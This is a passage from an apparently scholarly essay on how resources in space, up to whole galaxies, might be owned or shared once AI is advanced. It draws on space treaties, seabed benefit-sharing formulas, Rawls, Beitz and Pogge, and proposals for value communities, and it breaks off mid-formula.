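The case for rewarding development also depends on how much of a thing's value comes from labour. Locke attributed nine-tenths of the value of the Earth's useful products to labour, and in most cases ninety-nine hundredths. If he was right, a farmer who keeps the land has taken very little from anyone. But AI could make labour so cheap that stars are the only scarce input. Most of a developed galaxy's value would then come from resources that were there before the probe arrived, which would weaken the first owner's claim to it.

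Settlers could be allowed to keep what they build but charged for the raw resource. Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* proposes a scheme like this for the Moon. People would compete to rent plots for a limited time and keep all their profits, while the rent went into a fund that helped others to compete. Such a charge would reduce the gain from arriving first, and so the incentive to race. Since rent from most galaxies could never reach the Earth, settlers bound for them would have to pay before they left, while someone could still stop the launch.

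## What space law says about claiming resources

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 would bind most governments that charged settlers before launch. The United States, Russia and China are all parties. The treaty applies to everything beyond the Earth and sets no outer limit, so its rules already cover a galaxy ten billion light-years away.

### Free to use but closed to claims

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, whatever their level of economic or scientific development, and calls exploration and use "the province of all mankind". All states may explore and use space, with free access to every area of a celestial body. Under Article II, no nation may appropriate outer space or celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". A government that farmed land on Mars for a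 century would therefore not own it, even if Locke was right that labour can create property in land.

These articles do not specify what the rest of mankind is owed. "Province of all mankind" could mean joint ownership as Cohen described it, where nobody may take a share without the others' agreement. It could also mean only that space is open to everyone, which is close to Nozick's starting point. The weaker reading fits the treaty's wording better, because the treaty applies the phrase to the exploration and use of space, not to space itself.

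### Whether the ban covers companies

According to The Space Review, most lawyers think nobody, including private parties, may own a celestial body. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty refers to "national" appropriation, but they don't think this wording exempts companies.

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for "national activities" in space, even when private companies carry them out. States must also authorise and continually supervise those companies. If a company's mining counts as a national activity, its seizure of a planet looks very much like national appropriation.

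The other reason is that ownership normally depends on a state to register the deed and evict trespassers. Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, a think tank's case for keeping space a commons, says this is why people until recently took the treaty to forbid private as well as public appropriation. If an American court upheld a company's title to Mars, the United States would be enforcing a claim that the treaty forbids it to make for itself.

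This second argument matters somewhat less in practice if the company can defend its claim alone, as Friedman imagines asteroid settlers doing. A company with superintelligent AI might hold a galaxy for as long as it liked without a court's help. It would still have no legal title to sell, and at present nobody else could lawfully sell a galaxy to a possible buyer such as Aschenbrenner.

### Who owns ore once it leaves the ground

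Some national laws do allow ownership of extracted material. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own, use and sell the resources they obtain from asteroids and other bodies, while disclaiming any American ownership of the bodies themselves. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. EJIL Blog's *What on Earth is Happening to Space Law?* points out that technology companies were the likely beneficiaries, at a time when mining was thought to be at least 20 years off. The United Arab Emirates and Japan have since adopted resource laws too. Mak's *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* places Italy's general space law of June 2025 in the same movement.

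Supporters usually draw a comparison with fishing, where a boat's crew can own their catch without owning the sea. They add that Article II doesn't mention resources. Opponents can reply that the phrase "by any other means" is broad, and that a state can hardly give away what it isn't allowed to own.

Under the American law, what a company owns depends on when it has "obtained" a resource, a word that Durrani, writing in a Columbia University law journal, finds open to conflicting interpretations. If a company obtains ore by digging it up, it owns the ore it has dug up. But if finding the ore or fencing it off were enough, the company would own the whole deposit, which is hard to distinguish from owning the ground.

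Lawyers disagree about how much consensus there is that extracting space resources is lawful. IISL's *Space Resources*, from the International Institute of Space Law, describes an emerging consensus that extraction is lawful as long as it respects Article II. ESIL's *Space Mining in Practice*, from the European Society of International Law, calls the question highly controversial among both states and experts. The second description fits better, at least for states. At the UN space committee's 2025 session, some governments still argued that the national laws were incompatible with the treaty, according to the National Space Society's report, NSS (2025).

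What states do under a treaty, and what other states accept, is evidence of what the treaty means, though a few national laws can't settle the question. Brian Israel argues in *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* that the American law mattered less for its content than as a sign of a change in how space law is made and who makes it.

The United States then built up such practice deliberately. A 2020 executive order, published by SpaceNews, committed the government to seek agreements on space resources with like-minded states. That year, NASA also offered to buy lunar samples from private companies, one of which agreed to sell its sample for a dollar. NASA's aim was to set a precedent, according to a news report cited in *Space Mining*, a chapter by Michael Byers and Aaron Boley.

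The Artemis Accords, also from 2020, are non-binding principles for civil space exploration. Their signatories affirm "that the extraction of space resources does not inherently constitute national appropriation". *Trump calls for outer space "development" on election night* (Novelly, 2026) quotes this clause beside Article II. The word "inherently" means that some extraction could still count as appropriation, but the clause doesn't specify how much extraction would.

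The Artemis Accords began with eight signatories. *Oman signed the Artemis Accords* (2026) reports that Oman became the 61st in January 2026. In *Lunar Takes #2*, Jardine counted 76 by 20 October, about two-fifths of the UN's members. China and Russia lead a rival group of 13 states that plans a lunar research station. Only five countries have soft-landed a spacecraft on the Moon, so most signatories have endorsed a rule they can't yet use themselves.

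That rule resembles Locke's account of gathering acorns, but without his limits. Whoever gathers a resource owns it, and nothing in the clause caps the quantity or reserves any for others. The closest the treaty comes to such a limit is Article IX, which requires states to have "due regard" for one another's interests and to consult before doing anything likely to cause harmful interference. The 1979 Moon Agreement went further by declaring the Moon the common heritage of mankind, but few states joined it.

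### The UN's draft principles

The UN's space committee has given the dispute to a working group. Under the plan in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group should finish a first set of nonbinding principles in 2027. The committee would then have to agree on them by consensus, and the General Assembly might adopt them as a resolution.

In July 2025, the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, divided their *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* into two parts. The first covers matters on which states broadly agreed, including a ban on mining in a way that amounts to national appropriation. The second contains proposals on which they didn't, including a clause on extraction almost identical to the one in the Artemis Accords. Other proposals would permit temporary safety zones around mining sites or allow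 for later rules on sharing benefits and licensing miners. In October 2025, Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* still listed the extraction clause among those without a common understanding.

In April 2026, Freeland told the committee's legal subcommittee that the group aimed for consensus by 2027, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. A consolidated draft followed in September. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, describes how earlier alternatives were selected, combined or dropped for the draft. Six meetings were planned before the next session in April 2027. Ünüvar thinks the principles could become the foundation of international law on space resources. But consensus gives every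 member a veto, so the wording is likely to be vague on the points that matter most for ownership.

### When the resource is a whole star

Owning ore without owning the ground makes sense when a miner takes a little, but not when the miner takes everything. The builder of Armstrong and Sandberg's solar swarm could dismantle Mercury without ever owning the planet, by owning each load of rock as it leaves the surface. By the end, all of Mercury would be extracted material, and there would be no ground left for Article II to protect. The July 2025 draft contains a possible rule against destroying a celestial body for its resources, but states hadn't agreed on that part of the draft.

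Someone could take nearly everything useful from a star while leaving nearly all its matter in place. The sun turns about four million tonnes of its mass into light every second, which adds up to less than a thousandth of its total mass over ten billion years. A company that surrounded the sun with collectors could use all of that light and leave more than 99.9% of the mass untouched, but nobody else would get any benefit from the star.

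Starlight may not count as a resource. Freeland and Ahmed's draft contains words that would exclude solar energy from the definition of "space resources", though they are in brackets, which usually means the text is unsettled. The exclusion is sensible for present missions, since one spacecraft's solar panels leave plenty of light for the next. But the principles on extraction would then not apply to starlight, the most valuable thing in the cosmic endowment.

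An earlier treaty left a similar gap. In *Resource Extraction in Outer Space*, a discussion among international lawyers, Charlotte Verdon points out that the law of the deep seabed covered only minerals because its negotiators didn't know that anything lived there without sunlight.

The older treaty might still apply. A permanent shell of collectors around a star looks like "use or occupation", and a safety zone to protect it would enclose the entire star. The shell would also shut out other states, contrary to Article I. So a complete shell would probably break the treaty, but a few collectors plainly wouldn't. The treaty sets no limit between these extremes, though the proposal to give each person one nine-billionth of the sun's output would set one.

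Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, being in space doesn't change who owns an object, whether it was launched from Earth or built on a celestial body. A company would therefore still own collectors it sent from Earth. If the article also covers machines that build copies of themselves from local rock, a company could come to own most of a planet by turning it into equipment.

Even the meaning of "celestial body" could change. The term ordinarily includes stars, but one legal definition that The Space Review quotes covers only natural objects that people can't move from their orbits. Under that definition, the ban doesn't protect an asteroid small enough to tow, and it would cover fewer objects as engines improved. A civilisation able to take Mercury apart could presumably move many of the objects that the ban covers today.

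### The American declaration of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, President Trump issued a proclamation, *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (White House, 2026). It begins with America's "destiny" to expand its frontiers beyond the Earth. Its operative sentence declares the solar system and everything beyond it "the province of all humans", and open to exploration, development, use and a permanent presence by American citizens, consistent with US law and the country's international obligations (full text in Cowing, 2026, *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation*).

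The proclamation claims no territory and creates no property rights. Smith (2026) points out in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* that it also provides no direction or funding. Novelly calls it mostly symbolic, and Cowing wonders what it does that treaties hadn't done decades earlier. Because it defers to international obligations, it can't be read as permitting anything the Outer Space Treaty forbids.

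It includes the phrase "the province of all humans". Scott Pace, who was executive secretary of the National Space Council in Trump's first term, told Smith that the phrase is fully consistent with the treaty and doesn't make space a legal global commons. He added that earlier executive orders and the State Department under several administrations had taken the same position. If space were a legal commons, those who used it might need other countries' permission or owe them a share. On Pace's reading, everyone is free to go to space, and the first to arrive don't owe anything to others.

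Taken literally, the proclamation goes slightly further than the treaty, because it calls space itself, not just its exploration and use, the province of all humans. The same distinction appears in a disputed line of the UN negotiators' July 2025 preamble, where the words "the exploration and use of" are in brackets before "outer space is the province of all humankind". Pace is surely right about what the White House meant, because a government that intended to recognise everyone as a co-owner would hardly have done so in a promise to lead the settlement of space. A supporter of equal shares might still try to base an argument on the literal wording.

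### How much would hold beyond the solar system

Space law is easiest to enforce before launch. States must already authorise what their companies do in space, so Forethought's idea of requiring international approval for trips beyond the solar system would extend an existing duty. Under Freeland and Ahmed's draft, governments would also review each private mining project in full before permitting it. Once a probe has left, the "continuing supervision" that the law requires soon becomes impossible in practice, since a colony a million light-years away would take at least two million years to reply to a message.

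A government can also leave the treaty. Under Article XVI, withdrawal takes effect one year after written notice. Even light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a government that gave notice on the day it launched its probes would be out of the treaty years before they reached another star. Many lawyers believe that the ban on appropriation has become customary law, which would bind even a state that withdrew. But the treaty sets up no court and no penalties, and a country much more powerful than all its rivals would have little reason to fear a legal challenge.

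Within the solar system, a year might matter more. If a country's solar collectors doubled in number every month, it would have about 4,000 times as many by the time its notice expired. A government that expected such growth would have to either give notice early, which would warn its rivals, or break the treaty openly. The notice requirement is a modest safeguard, and it helps only if the rivals can still respond.

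Current law would hinder a fair division as well as a grab. The *AI 2040* lottery would give people permanent private ownership of galaxies, which the majority reading of Article II forbids, so the delegates would have to amend or replace the treaty. Under Article XV, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Even one state that refused could keep treating the winners' galaxies as unowned, and its citizens could claim the right to use them.

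The lack of owners also makes it easier to divide cosmic resources equally, because there is nobody to buy out. This advantage could disappear even if no treaty is amended. If states spend the next few decades accepting that whoever extracts a resource owns it, with no agreed limit on quantity, the people who control AI could cite that practice to claim the material when their machines start taking planets apart.

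## Nations as shareholders in the deep seabed and the Moon

Governments have already agreed that whoever extracts one unowned resource, the minerals of the deep seabed, must share the proceeds. These minerals include nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, found in lumps of rock that lie mostly far from any coast. The seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which lawyers call the Area, covers about half of the ocean floor. Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) makes the Area common heritage, which means that it belongs to humanity as a whole and its benefits must be shared, though in practice the shareholders are states.

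### How Part XI works

Article 137 of the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* bars states, companies and individuals from appropriating any part of the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and forbids recognizing any such claim. All rights in its resources belong to "mankind as a whole", on whose behalf the International Seabed Authority acts. Nobody may sell minerals that are still in the ground, but a miner that follows the Authority's rules may sell what it recovers. American law similarly distinguishes between owning an asteroid and owning ore taken from it, but a seabed miner must also get a contract from the Authority and pay the Authority.

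The 1982 text also divided mining sites the way two children might share a cake, with one cutting and the other choosing. A company that wanted to mine had to divide its proposed area into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one part and reserved it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run. Since the company didn't know which part it would lose, it had no reason to make one better than the other.

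Other provisions went much further. Miners had to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and member states had to finance its first mine. Limits on output protected countries that mined the same metals on land. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference could start rewriting the system, and three-quarters of the members could eventually impose changes on the rest. According to *The common heritage of mankind* (1993), the Group of 77, an alliance of developing states, saw common heritage as a way to use new resources to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

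President Reagan refused to sign the convention, and most industrial countries stayed out. By late 1993 enough states had ratified it to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. Few had the money or technology to mine the seabed.

A 1994 agreement rewrote Part XI to win over the industrial states. It ended the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on output and the duty to finance the Enterprise, and it removed the power to impose a new system by a three-quarters vote. It also changed who could block decisions by the Authority's 36-member Council. The four seats for major consumers of the metals form one chamber and the four for major investors in seabed mining form another, and three votes in either can stop a decision. The Finance Committee drafts the rules for sharing revenue. It includes the five largest contributors to the budget and decides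 important matters by consensus, so any one of them can hold up a formula.

Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined over the next few years. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it. The duty to share survived, but the countries most able to mine gained a veto over how to carry it out. A treaty on galaxies would probably need to offer a similar veto to the governments that control AI.

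### A formula for royalties

The convention requires "equitable" sharing without defining it. The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* (2021) compares three formulas. All of them start from the idea that every person has an equal claim, and then give more to poor countries. If *P* is a country's part of the members' total population, *y* is its income per head and *G* is the average of *y* across members, the basic formula gives the country

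*P*(*G*/*y*)^η / the sum of *P*(*G*/*y*)^η over all members.

The number η sets how strongly the formula favours the poor. If it is 0, every person counts equally, and if it is 1, a person in a country half as rich counts twice as much. To find a value that governments already seemed to accept, the study treated their contributions to the UN budget as an income tax and calculated how much concern for inequality the rates implied, which gave a value of about 1. A value of 2 would greatly help a few countries but leave more members worse off than better off.

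The study uses Ghana as its example. Ghana had 0.437% of the members' people and an income of $1,488 a head, against an average of $14,359, so each Ghanaian is weighted by the ratio of the two incomes, 9.65. Multiplying 0.00437 by 9.65 gives 0.0421, and dividing that by the total for all members, 6.362, gives Ghana 0.66% of the royalties. India had about 47 times as many people and a similar income per head, and it gets 30.8%. At an income of roughly $5,000 a head, Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of about 11,000 people, would get about 0.00008%, or $770 out of every billion dollars.

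Members of the Finance Committee were unhappy with the wide spread, so the study added two alternatives. One sets a floor of about 0.001% and a ceiling of 16.31%, the largest share of the Authority's budget that any member pays. The other, called the geometric mean, takes the square root of each country's figure before converting the results to percentages. The table shows each country's share of the royalties and, in brackets, what $1 billion would yield per person. Tuvalu's figures, and Ghana's under the two alternatives, are approximate and calculated from the study's formulas.

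| Formula | India | Ghana | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30.8% (23 cents) | 0.66% (23 cents) | 0.00008% (7 cents) |
| Floor and ceiling | 16.3% (12 cents) | 0.8% (28 cents) | 0.001% ($1) |
| Geometric mean | 7.8% (6 cents) | 1.1% (40 cents) | 0.012% ($11) |

The study prefers the geometric mean because it makes the shares most equal between states. But a formula can look fairer simply because it compares governments instead of people. Under the geometric mean, a Tuvaluan would get about 190 times as much as an Indian, even though Tuvalu is richer per head. India, with a fifth of the members' total population, would get less than a twelfth of the money.

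Michael Lodge, the Authority's secretary-general at the time, suggests in the foreword that the method could serve as a template for sharing "celestial resources". But the Authority could recalculate royalties every year as countries grew richer or poorer, whereas a permanent division of galaxies would be based on a single year's incomes. A division in 1990 would have treated China as one of the world's poorest countries. Counting each person equally is safer for a permanent division.

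The study also finds no guidance in the convention or the 1994 agreement on how to divide benefits between people alive now and people born later. It suggests a fund that would spend only its investment returns, so that payments could continue after the mines closed. A reserve of galaxies would similarly provide for latecomers in space.

### The seabed regime in 2026

Nobody has received any royalties, because commercial mining in the Area hasn't begun. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts (Center for Biological Diversity, *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*, 2026) but had approved none for commercial mining (Greenpeace, 2026). Its Council met in July and again failed to finish the mining rules (Hutchins, *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework... again*, 2026). By then 43 governments supported a moratorium. The 172-member Assembly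 ended without agreement a few days later (wallstreetONLINE, *Staaten einigen sich nicht auf Regeln*, 2026). The talks made progress on test mining and on provisions against monopolies (IISD, *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*).

The sums may be small. *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, a study by Bombaka and Tippet for Greenpeace, concludes that the current proposals would return virtually nothing to developing countries, while most of the value would go to a handful of companies. Greenpeace campaigns against seabed mining, so it had an interest in that result. But the Authority's own study also predicts that each state's payments will be small in the early years, and gives this as one reason for considering shared projects instead of cash.

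The United States has begun to bypass the Authority. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to help companies mine the seabed under American law, including in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, then announced it would seek permission through its American subsidiary, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) recounts. Two of the firm's other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold exploration contracts from the Authority for sites from the areas reserved for developing countries. A small state's share can thus benefit a foreign company even if the state never sells it.

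The American ocean agency NOAA has since certified the firm's exploration application. This was its first such step under the seabed mining law since Trump took office, and conservation groups sued over it in September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision on an exploration licence and a commercial permit by mid-December.

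The Authority opened an inquiry into whether its contractors had broken their obligations. The two subsidiaries responded by taking the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an international court that had never before heard a dispute between opposing parties. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber issued temporary orders on how the Authority should use its powers until the case is decided. According to EJIL: Talk!, the orders leave the main dispute open.

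The seabed regime lasted for decades while mining was too expensive to make breaking the rules worthwhile. It came under serious strain only when a powerful country outside the treaty wanted the metals. The regime can still put some pressure on such a country because most potential buyers are in member states, which have promised not to recognise claims made outside the system. A company that settled a galaxy would not face this pressure, because it could use the galaxy's resources there and would not need buyers.

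### Why the Moon Agreement failed

The UN General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement in 1979, when the seabed negotiations were well under way. Article 11 makes the Moon and its resources common heritage, and the agreement applies the same rules to other bodies in the solar system. No state, company or person may own the surface, the subsurface or resources "in place". When mining is about to become feasible, the parties must set up an international regime to manage it and share the benefits equitably. The regime must give special consideration to the needs of developing countries and the efforts of countries that helped explore the Moon.

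Article 11 therefore recognises both need and contribution but sets no rule for weighing them. Only states that join the agreement receive shares. The agreement covers only the solar system, so almost all of the cosmic endowment would fall under the Outer Space Treaty.

By 2023 only 18 states had joined the Moon Agreement, and Saudi Arabia withdrew at the start of 2024. No country that has launched its own astronauts has ratified it. In the United States, the L5 Society, a group that wanted people to live in space, lobbied the Senate against it. Its members feared that investors wouldn't pay for a lunar mine if a future authority might take much of the profit. They had an example in the seabed talks, where negotiators were then drafting provisions for the Enterprise and the compulsory sale of technology.

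Governments that joined the agreement also had to promise to accept a regime whose terms nobody knew. Countries with space programmes might lose by joining and had no clear prospect of gain. Poor countries would gain a share of mines that might not exist for generations, and that share was worth little unless the spacefaring countries joined too.

The Law of the Sea Convention gave coastal states rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore and protected the passage of ships through straits, so governments that disliked Part XI could still want the rest of the treaty. The Moon Agreement offered no comparable benefits, so states had little reason to join unless they liked its plan for sharing. Negotiators who wanted a fair division of galaxies might do better to include it in a treaty that powerful governments already need, such as the agreement in *AI 2040* to slow down the race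 between AI developers.

### What nations can and can't do

Nations have a great practical advantage as shareholders because they already have governments that can bargain, courts that can hear disputes and armies that can resist a seizure. They can also make deals that cover several subjects at once. Individuals scattered around the world could hardly have negotiated the 1994 agreement, and no company would have had much reason to listen to them.

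But states have very different populations. If the 193 members of the UN divided 20 billion galaxies equally, each would get about 104 million. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people, so each Tuvaluan would have about 10,000 galaxies. India has about 1.45 billion, so fourteen Indians would have to share one galaxy. A Tuvaluan would hold roughly 145,000 times as much as an Indian simply because of where borders were drawn.

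Equal shares per state would also reward secession, much as an open list rewards copying. The Soviet Union broke up into fifteen countries, which would have turned one share into fifteen. Dividing by population removes both problems, but then the claim rests on the people, and it isn't obvious why their government should hold their share.

Governments may also keep what is meant for their citizens. The International Seabed Authority concedes in its study that there is no guarantee governments would spend royalties on their people. Oil has made the ruling family of Equatorial Guinea extremely rich while much of the population has stayed poor. Owning 100 million galaxies could keep such a ruler in power permanently, since AI systems could do the work and fighting for which rulers now depend on other people. Even in a well-governed democracy, citizens may disagree about what to do with a galaxy,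 and may have more in common with a cross-border community that shares their values than with their neighbours.

### Rawls and his cosmopolitan critics

The philosopher John Rawls gives the best-known argument for treating nations as the parties to global justice. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagines representatives of peoples, not of individuals, agreeing on international rules. They accept a duty to help societies too poor to sustain decent institutions. The duty ends once a society can manage its own affairs, however much richer its neighbours are.

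Rawls defends this limit with the example of two countries that start out equally wealthy. One saves and builds up its industry, while the other prefers a slower, more pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax it for the benefit of the second, because each people chose freely and should live with the result. He also holds that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and hardly at all on its natural resources, so luck in the distribution of resources doesn't trouble him much.

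Charles Beitz had argued the opposite in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He reasons that nobody deserves to be born above an oil field, and that representatives who didn't know which country had the oil would insist on a rule for sharing natural resources, in case theirs had none. Thomas Pogge agrees that persons are what ultimately matter, and adds in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that the present system does active harm because other countries let whoever holds power in a state sell its resources. This gives ambitious officers a reason to seize power and dictators the money to keep it.

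Beitz has the stronger argument about galaxies. No people's culture or savings created the stars, and no nation has yet built a way of life around owning them. Political culture may explain why Japan is rich despite having few minerals, but it can't give a people the energy of a star it doesn't own. Rawls's example would apply later, if two peoples received equal shares and one wasted its share.

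Rawls's limit on the duty to help is harder to dismiss. If AI made everyone comfortable, every people might be able to sustain decent institutions, and the duty would require no further sharing. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether people have claims to galaxies only because a decent society needs them, or also because galaxies could support longer lives and larger projects.

Rawls also argues, in a point that survives the cosmopolitan objections, that land deteriorates unless a definite agent is responsible for it and bears the loss from neglecting it, and that a people has this role in its own territory. This is a reason to let nations look after a resource, but it leaves open who should receive the benefits. Pogge's global resources dividend similarly separates control from benefit. Governments would keep control of the resources in their territory but pay a small part of the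 value of whatever they used or sold into a fund for the world's poor.

### States negotiate and persons hold the shares

A hybrid could use governments to negotiate, which they do well, without making them the owners. Their delegates would agree on a treaty that gives every person an equal share in that person's own name. India's delegation would represent 1.45 billion shareholders, but the Indian state would own no galaxies. *AI 2040* has this structure, with national delegates agreeing on a lottery whose tickets belong to individuals.

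Whether personal ownership meant anything would depend on the details. People would have to keep their shares when they emigrated, or governments could use the threat of losing them to stop people from leaving. Governments couldn't be the only ones to keep the register, because a ruler might leave out a persecuted minority or invent a million citizens and collect their shares. Stateless people and refugees would need a way to register directly with an international body. People might also have to claim their shares in person, as most Russians did with their privatization vouchers.

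Holders would then need protection from their own governments. The seabed system offers no model, because under the convention the Authority deals with states, and citizens have no individual share to claim if their ruler pockets the royalties. Under the hybrid, a citizen could take the case to an international court, and other governments could refuse to recognise the stolen title. Since most people would depend on someone else to launch their probes, a government that controlled the launch sites could still demand their galaxies in return. A ban on transfers would therefore have to cover transfers to governments as well as to private buyers.

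## Communities of shared values as shareholders

National borders rarely group people by their values. People who want most of space left wild, for example, may live in every country but be a minority everywhere. If one person in a thousand holds this view, equal per-capita shares of 2.5 galaxies would give these 8 million people 20 million galaxies in total. But if nations held the shares and decided how to use them by majority vote, the same 8 million people could lose every vote and get nothing. One remedy is to let people who share an ideal hold shares together as a value community.

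### Why ideals might never converge

The case for giving shares to communities of shared values depends on people still disagreeing after they have thought things through. If everyone would eventually reach the same ideal, they would need time to think, and giving each community its own galaxies would serve little purpose.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues against expecting agreement. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Once AI has provided plenty of both, people will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might fill a galaxy with minds that feel uniform bliss and want almost nothing. Someone who thinks a good life means getting what you want would see little value there. Forethought compares people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot,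 so they must still be close together, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

The comparison with walkers assumes that nothing leads people toward the same values. Forethought accepts that agreement is more likely if there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover, but doubts that people would act on a truth that seemed alien to them or required sacrifice. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes, but many people would choose advisers who shared their starting assumptions.

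The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, hoped to avoid dividing things up by ideal. He proposed that a powerful AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, adds that where they disagree, the AI should generally leave people alone. For example, it should stop a machine from wiping out humanity, but not choose everyone's pizza toppings. Leaving people alone works for toppings because one person's choice doesn't use up another's. But two groups can't both have the Andromeda galaxy, so an AI that left them alone would in effect give it to whoever got there first.

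Yudkowsky also worried that if four-fifths of humanity turned out to be selfish even after reflection, they might let anyone with enough computing power create minds and torture them, or take away the other fifth's vote. Separate shares would protect that fifth's 4 billion galaxies, but not any minds tortured in the other 16 billion.

He still opposed starting with separate domains, because people who decide jointly can choose to divide things up later, but may be unable to revise a division once it is made. This concern is stronger in space, where some owners would soon be out of reach. It is a good reason to delay the final division, but it doesn't settle who should hold the shares at that point.

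### Who belongs to which community

Somebody would have to decide where one community ends and the next begins. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes "humanity forever" people, who want a future with recognisably human values, and "worthy successor" people, who hope for a radically different one, perhaps run by other kinds of minds. Each camp would contain smaller ones. Forethought points out that even two people who agree that only total happiness matters may disagree about which experiences are best, and so about what to build. Officials could therefore count everyone who holds that view as one community or as thousands.

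Groups that look similar may also place little value on each other's projects. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Officials might group Annie and Bob together, even though neither wants the other's temples.

Membership is just as hard to establish. People could declare their allegiance, but pressure can change what they declare. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the Mormon Church gave up plural marriage after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If a community received more galaxies for each new member, it would have a strong reason to bribe or bully people into joining.

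An AI could instead assign people to communities according to what they would believe after long reflection. But Yudkowsky thinks that the harder a predicted wish would be to explain to the person today, the less it should count as a reason to take positive action on their behalf. Giving someone's share of the universe to a creed they currently reject would be an extreme case of acting on such a wish.

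### Why weights lead back to persons

Suppose there are three communities, with 5 billion, 2.5 billion and 500 million members. The table shows how many galaxies each would get, with the number per member in brackets.

| Community | Equal weight | Equal weight after the smallest splits in two | Weight by membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 6.7 billion (1.3) | 5 billion (1) | 12.5 billion (2.5) |
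| Middle | 6.7 billion (2.7) | 5 billion (2) | 6.25 billion (2.5) |
| Smallest | 6.7 billion (13) | 10 billion (20) | 1.25 billion (2.5) |

If three communities have equal weights, the smallest could raise its share from a third to a half by splitting in two over a doctrinal difference, or to 83% by splitting into ten. In general, if one of *n* communities splits into *s* parts, those parts together get *s*/(*n* − 1 + *s*) of the total. The other communities would have to split too to protect themselves. If each person could belong to only one community, the process would end with 8 billion one-member communities, which is equivalent to equal per-capita shares.

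A compromise between the two rules doesn't solve the problem. If weight grew with the square root of membership, a community that split in half would increase its combined weight by 41%. Let *f*(*m*) be the weight of a community with *m* members. To remove any gain from splitting or merging, the rule must satisfy *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) for all sizes *a* and *b*, which means that *f*(*m*) = *m* × *f*(1). Each community must therefore get exactly what its members would have received separately, so in effect persons hold the shares and communities pool them.

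This argument doesn't prove that people's shares should be equal. A reader's comment on the Arbital page lists other possible weights, including people's present influence and the number of descendants they would have had. If a billionaire had extra weight, it could move with them between communities, and communities still wouldn't gain by splitting, so the case for equality has to come from equal regard for persons.

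### Children, dissenters and mixed values

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, so children would be entitled to about 5 billion galaxies. If communities held those shares, the use of each child's share would depend on what the parents believed on the day of the division. An AI couldn't just ask what an infant would want on reflection because, as Yudkowsky observes, the aim of growing into an adult human comes from genes and parents and may not exist in a six-month-old's mind at all. It would be safer for a trustee to hold each share in the child's name and keep parents from committing it to a pool.

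Dissenters need similar protection. Suppose a community of a million people pools 2.5 million galaxies, and a tenth of its members lose their faith. If the community owns everything, they can leave only by giving up their share, which gives its leaders great power over them. If the members own the galaxies, the dissenters can take 250,000 with them. Dividing the galaxies this way is simple before anyone sets out. Later, the dissenters might be scattered across galaxies they couldn't travel between, so a right to leave would have to mean a right to part of the galaxy they lived in.

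Most people also care about more than one thing. Imagine that everyone gives 60% of their concern to preserving wild places and 40% to scientific discovery. If each person had to join one community, everyone might join the conservationists, and the scientists would get no galaxies. If people could instead split their shares 60/40, the scientists would get 8 billion galaxies.

Serving several values in the same galaxy may work better still. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes a man who longs to see Paris but worries about the flight's carbon emissions. He goes and pays to offset twice the emissions, which satisfies both his wishes and his conscience better than staying home. Someone who loved both wilderness and science might likewise prefer a wild galaxy with a few observatories to a separate galaxy for each.

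### A trade that benefits both sides

Ord calls an exchange a moral trade if differences in the parties' moral views make it possible. In one of his examples, two colleagues are about to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign. They agree to send both sums to Oxfam instead, a charity they both support, and each thinks the world is better for it.

Galaxies offer larger gains. Forethought imagines that people with common-sense values take the Milky Way, while those who want as much wellbeing as possible take every other galaxy. To put numbers on this, suppose that a home group cares mostly about the 55 galaxies of the Local Group and that a quantity group cares only about how many galaxies it gets. If the home group receives a fraction *h* of the Local Group and a fraction *d* of everything beyond it, let its utility be

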